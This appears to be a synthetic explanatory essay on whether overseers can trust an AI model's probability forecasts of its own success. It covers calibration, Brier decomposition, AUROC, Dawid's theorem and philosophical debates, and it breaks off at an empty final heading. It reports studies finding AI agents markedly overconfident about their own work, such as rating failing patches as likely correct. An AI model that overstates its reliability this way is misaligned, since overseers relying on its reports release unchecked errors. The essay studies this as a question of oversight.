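# Should overseers trust a model's forecasts of its own reliability?

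## The question, and how probability forecasts are judged

A self-forecast is a probability or rate that an AI model states for its own correctness, success, failure or future behavior. An overseer is a person or system that must decide how far to rely on the model, and self-forecasts can inform that decision. In the simplest case, the model finishes a piece of work and attaches an estimate, such as "90% likely to be correct," and the overseer either releases the work unchecked or pays for a review. If the estimates are good, the overseer can send only the doubtful work to reviewers, but if they are bad, the same routine releases errors that the model rated as likely correct.

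*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who wants to hand a software repair to an AI agent. Before any code exists, the model estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through, another agent built on the same model reviews the progress and estimates 78%. A reviewing agent gives the finished patch a 92% chance, and one told to look for bugs still gives it 85%, but the patch fails.

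One failure proves little, since even when a forecast of 92% is sound, about one in twelve such tasks should fail. To judge the forecasts, an overseer needs many of them, their outcomes, and measures that statisticians developed largely for weather forecasts.

### Four things a model can forecast about itself

The most familiar kind of self-forecast is a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that the answer was true.

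In-advance confidence is an estimate the model gives before it attempts the task. Kadavath and colleagues studied a version for questions, the probability that "I know", and Kaddour and colleagues extended it to whole tasks as the probability that "I succeed". *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, points out that an agent can use such an estimate to decide how many steps to spend or whether to pass the job to a stronger model. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) write in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that an agent that can foresee its failures is also a more dangerous tool for an attacker, because a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection. A model that reasons at length before replying may solve a short task in its hidden reasoning, in which case its estimate is no longer made in advance. Barkan and colleagues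 therefore switched that reasoning off for their single-step tasks.

A model can also predict the rate of some behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, among other things, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The outcome of such a forecast is a frequency, and measuring it requires running the model many times.

Finally, a model can claim to be reliable in general, as in "when I say 90%, you can take it as 90%," which no single outcome can confirm or refute.

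This general claim raises a puzzle. If a forecaster suspected that the things it called 90% likely happened only 70% of the time, it would have good reason to say 70% instead, which would remove the suspicion. A forecaster with coherent beliefs that sees how its earlier forecasts turned out therefore seems bound to trust its own numbers, whatever its real record. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a theorem to that effect. But if good and bad forecasters alike would vouch for themselves, an overseer seems to learn nothing when one does. The individual forecasts are still worth keeping, because each one has an outcome, and an overseer can count how often the predicted events happened.

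### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Suppose an overconfident model attempts 100 tasks. It states a 90% chance of success on 60 of them and succeeds on 48 (80%). On the other 40, it states a 70% chance and succeeds on only 12 (30%).

This model is overconfident by 22 percentage points, which is its average stated probability (0.82) minus its actual success rate (0.60). Real gaps can be larger. Kaddour and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex review patches written by the same model for 100 software tasks. On average, the reviews gave a patch a 73% chance of working, but only 35% of the patches worked.

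Overconfidence is an average, though, and errors in opposite directions cancel in it. The usual remedy is the expected calibration error, or ECE: group the forecasts by stated probability, take the absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. In symbols, with $Z$ for the stated probability and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as

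$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z|\,\big].$$

For the 100 tasks, this is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. It equals the overconfidence only because both gaps have the same sign.

The model in the example uses only two numbers. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, and the result depends on how they do it. Wide bins can hide errors. If a model states 0.6 on tasks that succeed 80% of the time and 0.8 on equally many that succeed 60% of the time, a single bin holding both groups has an average forecast of 0.7 and a success rate of 0.7, so it shows no error. Narrow bins hold too few cases each. With only one task per bin, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.7 would seem to be off by 0.42 on average. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) works out this trade-off and treats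 the number of bins as a statistical choice rather than a plotting choice. An ECE is hard to interpret without the binning and sample size behind it.

### The Brier score and its two parts

A more basic weakness of calibration as a test is that a forecaster can pass it without helping the overseer decide which work to check. Suppose another forecaster knows only that about 60% of such tasks succeed, and states 0.6 for each of the same 100 tasks. If 60 succeed, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Dawid mentions a rain forecaster like this in passing, and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the long-run rate.

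The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On the 100 tasks, each success forecast at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and each failure adds 0.81; at 0.7, they add 0.09 and 0.49. The total is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.09 + 28 × 0.49 = 25, or 0.25 per task. The constant forecaster scores 0.24, slightly better than the model, even though its forecasts are useless. Splitting the score into its components explains this result.

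If an event has probability $p$ and a forecaster states $x$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

$p$ can also be the observed frequency within a group of tasks that all received the forecast $x$. The first term on the right is then the squared difference between the forecast and the observed frequency. The second is the variance within the group, which does not depend on $x$. The average of the first term over all tasks is the calibration error, the average of the second is the refinement, and the Brier score is their sum. This calibration error differs from ECE because it squares the differences, while ECE uses their absolute values. The model's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.07, and its refinement is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.18.

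Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, suggest thinking of a forecaster as sorting cases into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. Calibration error measures how wrong the labels are, and refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin. Lower refinement is better, despite the name. In their illustration, rainy and dry days strictly alternate. A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one is miscalibrated but has sorted the days perfectly. Labels are easy to fix once the outcomes are known. In the earlier example, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.3 removes the calibration error without changing the sorting, so the Brier score falls to 0.18. Whether an overseer can make that correction before knowing all the outcomes is a separate question. Relabeling does not help the constant forecaster, who has only one bin.

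| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 on 60 tasks, 0.7 on 40 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always states 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Corrected to 0.8 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The last column measures discrimination and comes up below.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is $p$ gets the best expected score by stating exactly $p$, because that makes the first term zero. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, or strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so the score rewards exaggeration. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that the overall score splits into a calibration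 part and a refinement part under any proper rule, not just the Brier score.

A proper score can also be used to check how well a forecaster judges its own accuracy. The essay *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score it should expect if its probabilities were right. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster that states a probability $x$ and believes it expects a score of $x(1-x)$. The model with its 0.9s and 0.7s should therefore expect about 0.14, but it gets 0.25.

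Suppose an overseer earns 1 point for releasing good work, loses 2 for releasing bad work, and scores 0 for sending work to review. Releasing is then the better choice whenever the chance of success is above two thirds. An overseer who takes the model's forecasts at face value releases all 100 tasks and scores 60 − 80 = −20. With the constant forecaster, the overseer sends everything to review and scores 0. With the corrected forecasts, the overseer releases the 60 better tasks, sends the rest to review, and scores 48 − 24 = +24. These scores rank the forecasts in the same order as the Brier column. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that any decision problem of this sort generates its own proper scoring rule, and that the calibration error under that rule is exactly the loss from acting on the forecasts at face value. Here that loss is 44 points, the difference between +24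 and −20.

A Brier score means little without the success rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, notes that always forecasting the base rate $q$ scores $q(1-q)$. That is 0.24 at a 60% success rate and 0.09 at 90%, so a score of 0.15 is better than the constant forecast in the first case and worse in the second. Calibration depends on the mix of cases, which is why Matta, Naphade and Zou object in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* to using it as the main test of language models. If 20 of the 100 tasks had come from the better group and 80 from the worse, the success rate would have been 40%, and a constant forecast of 0.6 would have been overconfident by 20 points. The corrected forecasts would have stayed calibrated, provided the success rate within each group stayed the same.

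### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate successes from failures. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes AUROC for medical tests as the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen case and a randomly chosen non-case in the right order. Ties count as one half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

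The 60 successes and 40 failures in the example make 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. In 48 × 28 = 1,344 of them, the success got the higher forecast, 0.9 against 0.7. In 912 the two forecasts were equal, and in the remaining 144 the failure got the higher one. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. The constant forecaster ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

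AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the corrected forecasts also score 0.75, as would forecasts of 0.99 and 0.98. Refinement and AUROC usually move together, but not always. If the model had assigned 0.7 to the better group and 0.9 to the worse, refinement would still be 0.18, but AUROC would drop to 0.25.

### What an outsider could have worked out

An AUROC of 0.75 may not reflect self-knowledge. If the 60 better tasks were short and the 40 worse ones long, anyone with the task list could have sorted them just as well without consulting the model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that in their own "I know" experiments, the model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" One way to control for difficulty is to compare only repeated attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) calls the result within-task AUROC, and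 it is above 0.5 only if successful attempts tend to carry higher confidence than failed attempts at the same task. Even a high within-task AUROC doesn't establish self-knowledge, since an observer reading the attempt might notice the same warning signs.

The question would be settled by what philosophers call privileged access, which for a model means information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and records lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with the example of hunger, which a person can recognize in themselves without watching their own behavior, though nobody else can recognize it that way. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses another example to show why a correct self-report is not enough. An experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature and, when the subject wakes, holds up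 the thermometer and asks about a fever. The subject answers correctly, but anyone else in the room could do the same by reading the thermometer. The paper proposes counting a self-report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses no more computation.

A self-forecast that is only as good as an outside predictor's may still be useful if asking the model takes less work than building the predictor. But it gives an overseer no special reason to defer to the model about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents as a hypothesis the stronger view that, under the right questioning, a model can draw on internal computations that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behavior.

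Testing that requires another forecast to compare against. In cross-prediction, a second model predicts the first model's behavior, and the first model's self-forecast has to be more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar use several comparisons: other models' answers about themselves, answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and predictions from a separate model that reads the first model's record.

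An overseer holding the note with the 90% forecast therefore has three questions: whether the model's forecasts are calibrated, whether they discriminate between work that will hold up and work that won't, and whether they are better than an outsider's. The model with the 100 tasks discriminates but isn't calibrated, though the overseer could use its record to correct its forecasts. The record can't show whether the forecasts are better than an outsider's, because no outsider made forecasts for the same tasks.

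## Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

An overseer who has seen the overconfident model's record in the previous section will want to treat its next 90% forecast as closer to 80%. A coherent forecaster in the model's position could not make that correction. Because its probabilities obey the laws of probability and it updates them by conditioning on evidence, it must expect its 90% forecasts to come true 90% of the time. If it also sees how its earlier forecasts turned out, it must be certain that 90% of them will come true in the long run.

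### A single forecast

Suppose a forecaster will look at a task tomorrow and state the chance that it will succeed. Today it gives a 30% chance that the task is short, 20% that it is long but clearly specified, and 50% that it is long and vague. It would state 0.9 if the task is short or clearly specified, and 0.4 if it is long and vague.

Now assume that tomorrow's forecast turns out to be 0.9. That leaves only short tasks and clearly specified ones, and by the forecaster's own probabilities each kind has a 90% chance of success. The chance of success is then (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9. In general, for an event $A$ and a forecast $Q$,

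$$P(A \mid Q = q) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(A \mid I) \,\big|\, Q = q\big] = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q = q] = q,$$

where $P$ stands for the forecaster's present probabilities and $I$ for the information it will have when it makes the forecast. The middle step only uses the fact that $Q$ is $P(A \mid I)$. So by a coherent forecaster's own lights, the chance of an event, given that it forecasts $q$, is $q$. The quality of the forecasts plays no part in the derivation. A forecaster that states 0.9 for tasks that nearly always fail satisfies the identity too.

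### Dawid's theorem

The identity implies only that the forecaster's expected error is zero, which is compatible with a long run of errors in the same direction. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster must rule out such runs in its own case if it gets outcome feedback, meaning that it learns how each forecast turned out before making the next.

In Dawid's set-up, a forecaster states each day the probability of rain the next day. The forecaster remembers everything it has learned, including the outcomes of its earlier forecasts. It has a single prior $\Pi$, a probability distribution over everything it might ever observe, and makes each forecast by conditioning $\Pi$ on what it has observed so far.

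A critic then picks a test set of days and compares the forecasts with the weather on those days. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if not, let $q_i$ be the forecast for that day, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the critic includes the day and 0 if not. After $k$ days the test set contains $n_k = \sum_{i \le k} \xi_i$ days, and the critic compares the frequency of rain with the average forecast:

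$$\bar{Y}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \le k} \xi_i Y_i, \qquad \bar{q}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \le k} \xi_i q_i.$$

The theorem states that, with $\Pi$-probability 1, if $n_k$ grows without limit, then $\bar{Y}_k - \bar{q}_k$ goes to zero.

The critic must decide whether to include a day before its outcome arrives, using only what the forecaster knows at that point. Otherwise the critic could pick only the dry days, and the theorem would be false. Picking the days with forecasts close to 0.9 tests calibration in the ordinary sense, but the critic could also pick Sundays, days after rain, or days after three bad misses in a row, and the forecaster is certain of passing every such test. Overseers often know things the model doesn't, and the theorem no longer applies if they use that knowledge to choose tasks, for example by picking out those whose tests they know are broken.

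Dawid credits a simpler result to J. W. Pratt, who presented it in an unpublished Harvard seminar paper in 1962. Suppose that each day the forecaster gives a median for tomorrow's maximum temperature, a value it thinks the temperature is as likely as not to exceed. Given everything it knows today, including how often the temperature exceeded earlier medians, its probability that the temperature will exceed tomorrow's median is one half. To the forecaster, these events are therefore like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the temperature exceeds the median on 80 days out of 100, the forecaster has seen an outcome to which it gave a probability of less than one in a billion. It must attribute this to luck, and its probability for the next day is still one half.

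### The proof

The error of a forecast is $e_i = Y_i - q_i$. Because $q_i$ is the expected value of $Y_i$ given everything the forecaster knew the day before, the expected error is zero whatever the earlier errors were. The running total of errors is therefore a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. Selecting days in advance doesn't change this, for the same reason that a gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing which rounds to play.

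Next, Dawid shrinks the errors as the test set grows. The first error in the test set counts in full, the second counts one half, the third one third, and so on:

$$U_k = \sum_{i \le k} \frac{\xi_i\, e_i}{n_i},$$

where terms for days outside the test set count as zero. This total is a martingale as well. Errors on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4. The variance of $U_k$ can therefore never exceed

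$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41,$$

with $\pi$ here the usual constant. A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite limit with probability 1.

Kronecker's lemma, a standard result, completes the proof. It implies that if the shrunken errors add up to a finite limit, the plain average of the errors goes to zero. If the average error instead stayed near 0.1, the shrunken total would grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound.

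The same reasoning applies to finite records. Over a test set of 400 forecasts, a coherent forecaster assigns a probability of less than one in a thousand to a gap of ten percentage points or more between its average forecast and the observed frequency. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of this kind.

The proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities. It also requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes of its earlier forecasts, because otherwise it would not know its earlier errors. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster without this feedback need not expect to be calibrated.

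### Dawid's paradox

Dawid regarded his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would admit that they might be too. Yet a coherent forecaster who gets feedback must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run.

This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that no possible event should get probability zero. Nobody can always follow the rule, since a dart may land on any of infinitely many points and they can't all have positive probability. Dawid therefore proposed a weaker version that exempts events one can safely ignore, such as the dart hitting one exactly specified point. But one usually can't ignore miscalibration, so the theorem conflicts with even the weaker rule. Dawid wrote that this had "shaken" his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally.

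Dawid drew a practical conclusion from the paradox: "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." Suppose a forecaster notices that its 90% forecasts have come true 80% of the time, and recalibrates by saying 80% whenever it is inclined to say 90%. Because it already knew its record when it arrived at 90%, it now has two probabilities for the same event on the same information.

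A coherent forecaster can still learn from its record, but only in the ways its prior allows. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecaster treats the outcomes as tosses of a coin with unknown bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After $r$ successes in $n$ trials, its next forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, so 30 successes in 100 tasks lead to a forecast of about 30%. If the outcomes really are like coin tosses, the forecasts approach the true rate and are calibrated in fact as well as in the forecaster's opinion. Dawid shows that this holds much more generally, provided the truth is among the possibilities the prior covers.

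Suppose instead that successes and failures strictly alternate. The forecasts settle at about 50%, which matches the overall success rate. But if a critic picks only the tasks that follow a success, the forecasts are still about 50% and every task fails. The forecaster was certain at the outset that this would not happen. More data won't correct its forecasts, because its prior gave zero probability to an outcome depending on the one before.

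Dawid himself suggested that forecasters treat their probabilities as they would treat an external statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, which people use while it seems to work and modify or replace when its predictions clash with the facts. He conceded that a person who does this with their own beliefs is incoherent, and that nothing guarantees better calibration afterward. An overseer can lower the model's 90% to 80% without becoming incoherent, because the model really is external to the overseer and the adjustment is ordinary learning from evidence.

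### Kadane's reply

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem and saw no paradox in it. He considered coherence a very mild requirement. Coherent beliefs fit together, but that gives nobody else a reason to share them. For example, somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though Kadane would expect them to be proved wrong within days.

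Kadane also doubted that anyone has the kind of prior the theorem assumes. To state one, a forecaster would have to foresee every piece of data and every new meteorological theory that might ever reach it, decide in advance how it would respond to each, and then forget nothing. For a forecaster who could do all this, Kadane found the conclusion reasonable, since it amounts to believing that in the infinitely distant future one will have learned everything there is to learn about the next day's rain, apart from pure chance. Kadane also observed that no finite record of miscalibration can contradict a claim about a limit, and that the forecaster has already settled how it would respond to any record, so it has no reason to change anything now.

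The point about limits doesn't remove the difficulty, because by the finite bound above, a coherent forecaster gives almost no probability to missing by ten points over 400 forecasts. Kadane's remark that coherence is a mild requirement is more helpful. Whether a coherent forecaster is calibrated depends on how well its prior fits the world, which the theorem doesn't address.

### A world that defeats any given forecaster

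The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated whatever happened, because the forecaster's certainty of being calibrated would then always be justified. Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a prior existed. In 1985, Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does.

For any prior, the proof constructs a world in which the prior's forecasts are miscalibrated. In that world the true chance of rain each day is a function $f$ of the forecast $x$, and $f(x)$ never equals $x$. For example, $f$ can add 0.5 to forecasts of up to 0.5 and turn any higher forecast $x$ into $1 - x$. The true chance of rain is then 0.8 on days with a forecast of 0.3, and 0.1 on days with a forecast of 0.9. Rain falls independently on the days with a forecast of 0.9, so in the long run it rains on about 10% of them. The function must jump somewhere, as this one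 does at 0.5, because a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself always leaves at least one number unchanged.

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simpler version that involves no chance. An adversary controls the weather and makes it snow on every day when the forecast probability of snow is below one half, and on no other day.

A forecaster can't protect itself by adding Oakes's world to its prior. Doing so would change its forecasts, and the same construction would then produce another world in which the new forecasts fail. But the proof assumes that the adversary knows the probability the forecaster will state. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) examines forecasters that choose their forecasts partly at random. These forecasters can do better, as a later section explains.

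Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, so Oakes's world is no reason to expect miscalibration in practice. But the proof shows that coherence and feedback can't guarantee calibration without an assumption about the world.

### The charge of arrogance

Philosophers have since argued about whether the forecaster's certainty is a defect in Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are coherent probabilities updated by conditioning. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) argues that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. One of its examples is an agent who sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic. No finite number of digits can settle this, yet the agent must be certain that its opinion will converge to the truth.

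Suppose the agent is also open-minded, meaning that no finite run of digits fixes its opinion for good. Someone can then show it digits that fit a periodic string until it gives periodicity a probability of at least one half, switch to digits that push that probability below one half, and repeat this forever.

Belot makes the same complaint about calibration, using a game to define which sequences of weather are typical. Two players take turns adding a block of days to the sequence. Topologists count a set of sequences as negligible if the second player can always keep the result out of it. The second player can spoil a forecaster's calibration by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half, and continuing each turn until the average error, on either the high-forecast or the low-forecast days, exceeds 25 percentage points. The first player can't prevent this from recurring,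 so the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated are negligible, even though the forecaster gives them probability 1.

A set that is negligible in this sense can still have probability 1. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, point out that a fair coin will, with probability 1, land heads half the time in the long run, yet the set of sequences with that property is negligible. If rational people had to give positive probability to the set of topologically typical sequences, nobody could rationally believe that a coin was fair.

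The two philosophers don't think this refutes Belot. They think several critics misread him as requiring every rational agent to be modest about its long-run success. He needs only the weaker premise that such modesty is sometimes permissible, because standard Bayesianism always forbids it.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that a Bayesian can be modest by giving up countable additivity. Under this rule, when infinitely many mutually exclusive events can be listed one after another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already argued against requiring the rule, because it forbids belief in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Each number would have the same chance of winning, and those chances would add up to either zero or infinity, never to one. Without the rule, an agent can give positive probability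 to never reaching the truth, and Nielsen and Stewart prove that it can give positive probability to all its topologically large sets of failures at once. According to *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), agents with imprecise probabilities also avoid the charge of immodesty.

The escape has a drawback, which Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) show in *Deceptive Credences*. Some of these supposedly modest agents become certain of an answer whatever the data, and are sometimes certain of a falsehood. Although such an agent gave this some probability in advance, it goes on to act as though its certainty tracked the truth. Belot (2023), in *Edenic Orgulity*, restates the charge as a choice between two bets about a coin of unknown bias. The first is on naming its long-run frequency of heads, and the second is on whether that frequency is a rational number. A sensible person might decline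 the second bet, because finite data provide almost no evidence about it, but a standard Bayesian is certain of winning both.

This dispute matters little to an overseer, because it concerns infinite sequences and overseers only see finite records. The bound for 400 forecasts doesn't need countable additivity, as long as there are only finitely many possible observations at each step. A forecaster that follows Elga may doubt that it will be calibrated in the limit, but it must still be nearly certain that it will be close to calibrated over its next 400 tasks.

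### What a claim of calibration is worth as evidence

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 25% chance that a model is well calibrated, and the model then claims that it will be calibrated in the long run. The overseer should multiply the prior odds by the claim's likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a calibrated model would make the claim divided by the probability that a miscalibrated one would. If every coherent forecaster with feedback would make the claim, whether its forecasts are good or bad, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. The odds then stay at 1 to 3, because the claim is no evidence that the model is calibrated.

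A model's claim to be calibrated is no evidence at all only if good and bad models alike are coherent, receive feedback and report their probabilities honestly. Language models may fail any of these conditions, and if they do, the likelihood ratio has to be measured. If 95% of calibrated models and 90% of miscalibrated ones would make the claim, the ratio is about 1.06, and the overseer's probability that the model is calibrated rises from 25% to 26%. If a model instead admits that its 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, the overseer learns more. That model must fail at least one of the three conditions, and the overseer can check the figure.

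The theorem also covers only calibration. Coherent forecasters can disagree about how well their forecasts will separate successes from failures. One that knows it will always state 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24, while one that expects to state 0.95 half the time and 0.05 the other half expects about 0.05. Coherence therefore doesn't require a forecaster to claim that it sorts cases well, though a bad forecaster may also make that claim.

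Forecasts that vary from case to case can help an overseer tell which tasks are more likely to succeed. In the record of 100 tasks, the model stated 0.9 on 48 of the 60 tasks that succeeded and on 12 of the 40 that failed. A forecast of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. A forecast of 0.7, which the model gave to 12 of the successes and 28 of the failures, has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Applying these ratios to the overall success rate of 60% gives the corrected forecasts of 80% and 30%, which an overseer can use for new tasks if the pattern continues. The forecaster that always states 0.6 has a ratio of 1 on every task, so its forecasts leave the 60% estimate unchanged.

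The record is also evidence about the model's calibration. Forty-eight successes in 60 tasks forecast at 0.9 are about 14 times as likely if the true success rate for such tasks is 80% as if it is 90%. An overseer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 93% confident that the rate is 80%. A coherent model that has seen the same outcomes and still forecasts 0.9 has updated from its own prior, which the overseer need not share.

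## When a coherent forecaster should expect to be miscalibrated

Dawid's theorem covers forecasters that learn each outcome before they make the next forecast. Without that feedback, a coherent forecaster can be certain it will be miscalibrated. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated this with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. A forecaster that considers the two equally likely must state the chance of heads for each of 100 flips before seeing any of them. Coherence requires it to say 0.5 every time, although it knows the coin will land heads on all 100 flips or on none.

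The forecaster's expected error is still zero, since the expected number of heads is 50. It knows it will miss by 50 percentage points, but not in which direction. With feedback, it would forecast 0.5 for the first flip and then 1 or 0 for the other 99, all correctly.

Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that a forecaster that gets no feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events if and only if it regards the events as independent. Events are exchangeable when the forecaster's probability for a sequence of outcomes depends only on how many of the events happen, not on which ones. A batch of tasks that all look alike to the forecaster is an example.

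The variance of the observed frequency explains why. Let $p$ be the probability of each event, and let $c$ be the probability that two given events both happen, minus $p^2$. For $n$ events, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches $c$. The forecaster can therefore confidently expect a frequency close to $p$ only if $c$ is zero. In an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever, a $c$ of zero implies that the events are independent. For the coin, $c$ is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the frequency has a standard deviation of 0.5 however many flips there are.

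### Shared uncertainty about competence

A model can be in a milder version of the same position. Suppose it starts work in a new field and assigns equal probability to its success rate there being 90% or 50%. If the tasks look alike and it gets no feedback, it must forecast a 70% chance of success on each one. But by its own probabilities, it will succeed on either about 90 or about 50 tasks out of 100, and almost certainly not on 70. A model that was certain its success rate was 70% would make exactly the same forecasts.

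| | Sure that its rate is 70% | Thinks its rate is 90% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each task | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected successes in 100 tasks | 70 | 70 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 4.6 | 20 |
| Chance of 65 to 75 successes | 77% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that ten given tasks all succeed | 3% | 17% |

An overseer can tell the two models apart by asking for a probability distribution over the total number of successes. The difference affects whether the overseer should review some tasks before releasing the rest. Suppose again that the overseer gains 1 point for releasing good work, loses 2 for releasing bad work and scores 0 for a review. Releasing all 100 tasks has an expected score of +10 with either model, but with the unsure model the actual score will be close to +70 or −50. With that model, the overseer can raise the expected score to about +28 by reviewing ten tasks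 and releasing the other 90 only if at least eight of the ten are good. With the model that is sure of its rate, and right about it, ten reviews would lower the expected score by 1 point and the overseer would learn nothing new about the rate.

Asking about the total also tests coherence, because the mean of the forecaster's distribution for the total has to equal the sum of the individual forecasts. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) mentions evidence that people's estimates of how many questions they got right often differ from the number implied by their average confidence in the individual answers.

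Forecasters can learn about their own competence by attempting the tasks, even if nobody tells them how they did. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 experiment in which people and language models estimated their scores on tasks such as an image-identification game, both before and after doing them. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people seemed able to adjust afterward. A person who had predicted 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically then estimate about 16. The language models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

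### Harrison's argument

The same reasoning applies to unrelated questions answered by the same person. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that someone unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent. Dawid's examples of unrelated quantities are the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the Soviet Union. Suppose a person states a median for each and then learns that the tower is taller than their median. They have learned nothing about mercury, but it is now slightly more likely that they guess low in general, and therefore that the next true value will also exceed their median.

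Harrison expected such doubts to complicate practical decision analysis, though he did not think they made anyone irrational. One complication is that an analyst can no longer multiply the probabilities. If a job has ten steps and a model gives each a 70% chance of success, multiplying yields a 3% chance that they all succeed, but a model unsure of its competence should forecast 17%. Multiplying can also make a plan look safer than it is. If any one of three attempts would be enough, multiplying gives a 2.7% chance that all three fail, but the unsure model should forecast 6.3%.

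Dawid pointed out that Harrison's doubter cannot be coherent if they receive feedback after each forecast. Without feedback, the doubts are coherent. A model that gets no feedback can therefore coherently predict that its forecasts in a new field will probably be badly calibrated, but it can't coherently expect them to be too high, because it would then have to lower them.

If the overseer shows a coherent model that only half of its 0.7 forecasts came true, the model can lower its next such forecast to about 0.5 without contradicting itself, because it made the earlier forecasts before it saw the record.

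Kadane and Fischhoff consider a correction rule that replaces each stated probability with another number, whatever the event. If there are five equally likely possibilities, each has a probability of 0.2. The corrected numbers must still add up to 1, so the rule has to leave 0.2 unchanged, and an event made up of four of these possibilities has to stay at 0.8. The same argument works for other fractions, so the rule can't change anything if the numbers are coherent both before and after. A correction that depends on the kind of event can change the numbers and keep them coherent. For example, an overseer can lower a model's forecasts of success from 0.9 to 0.8 and raise its forecasts of failure from 0.1 to 0.2.

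### Feedback and memory in language models

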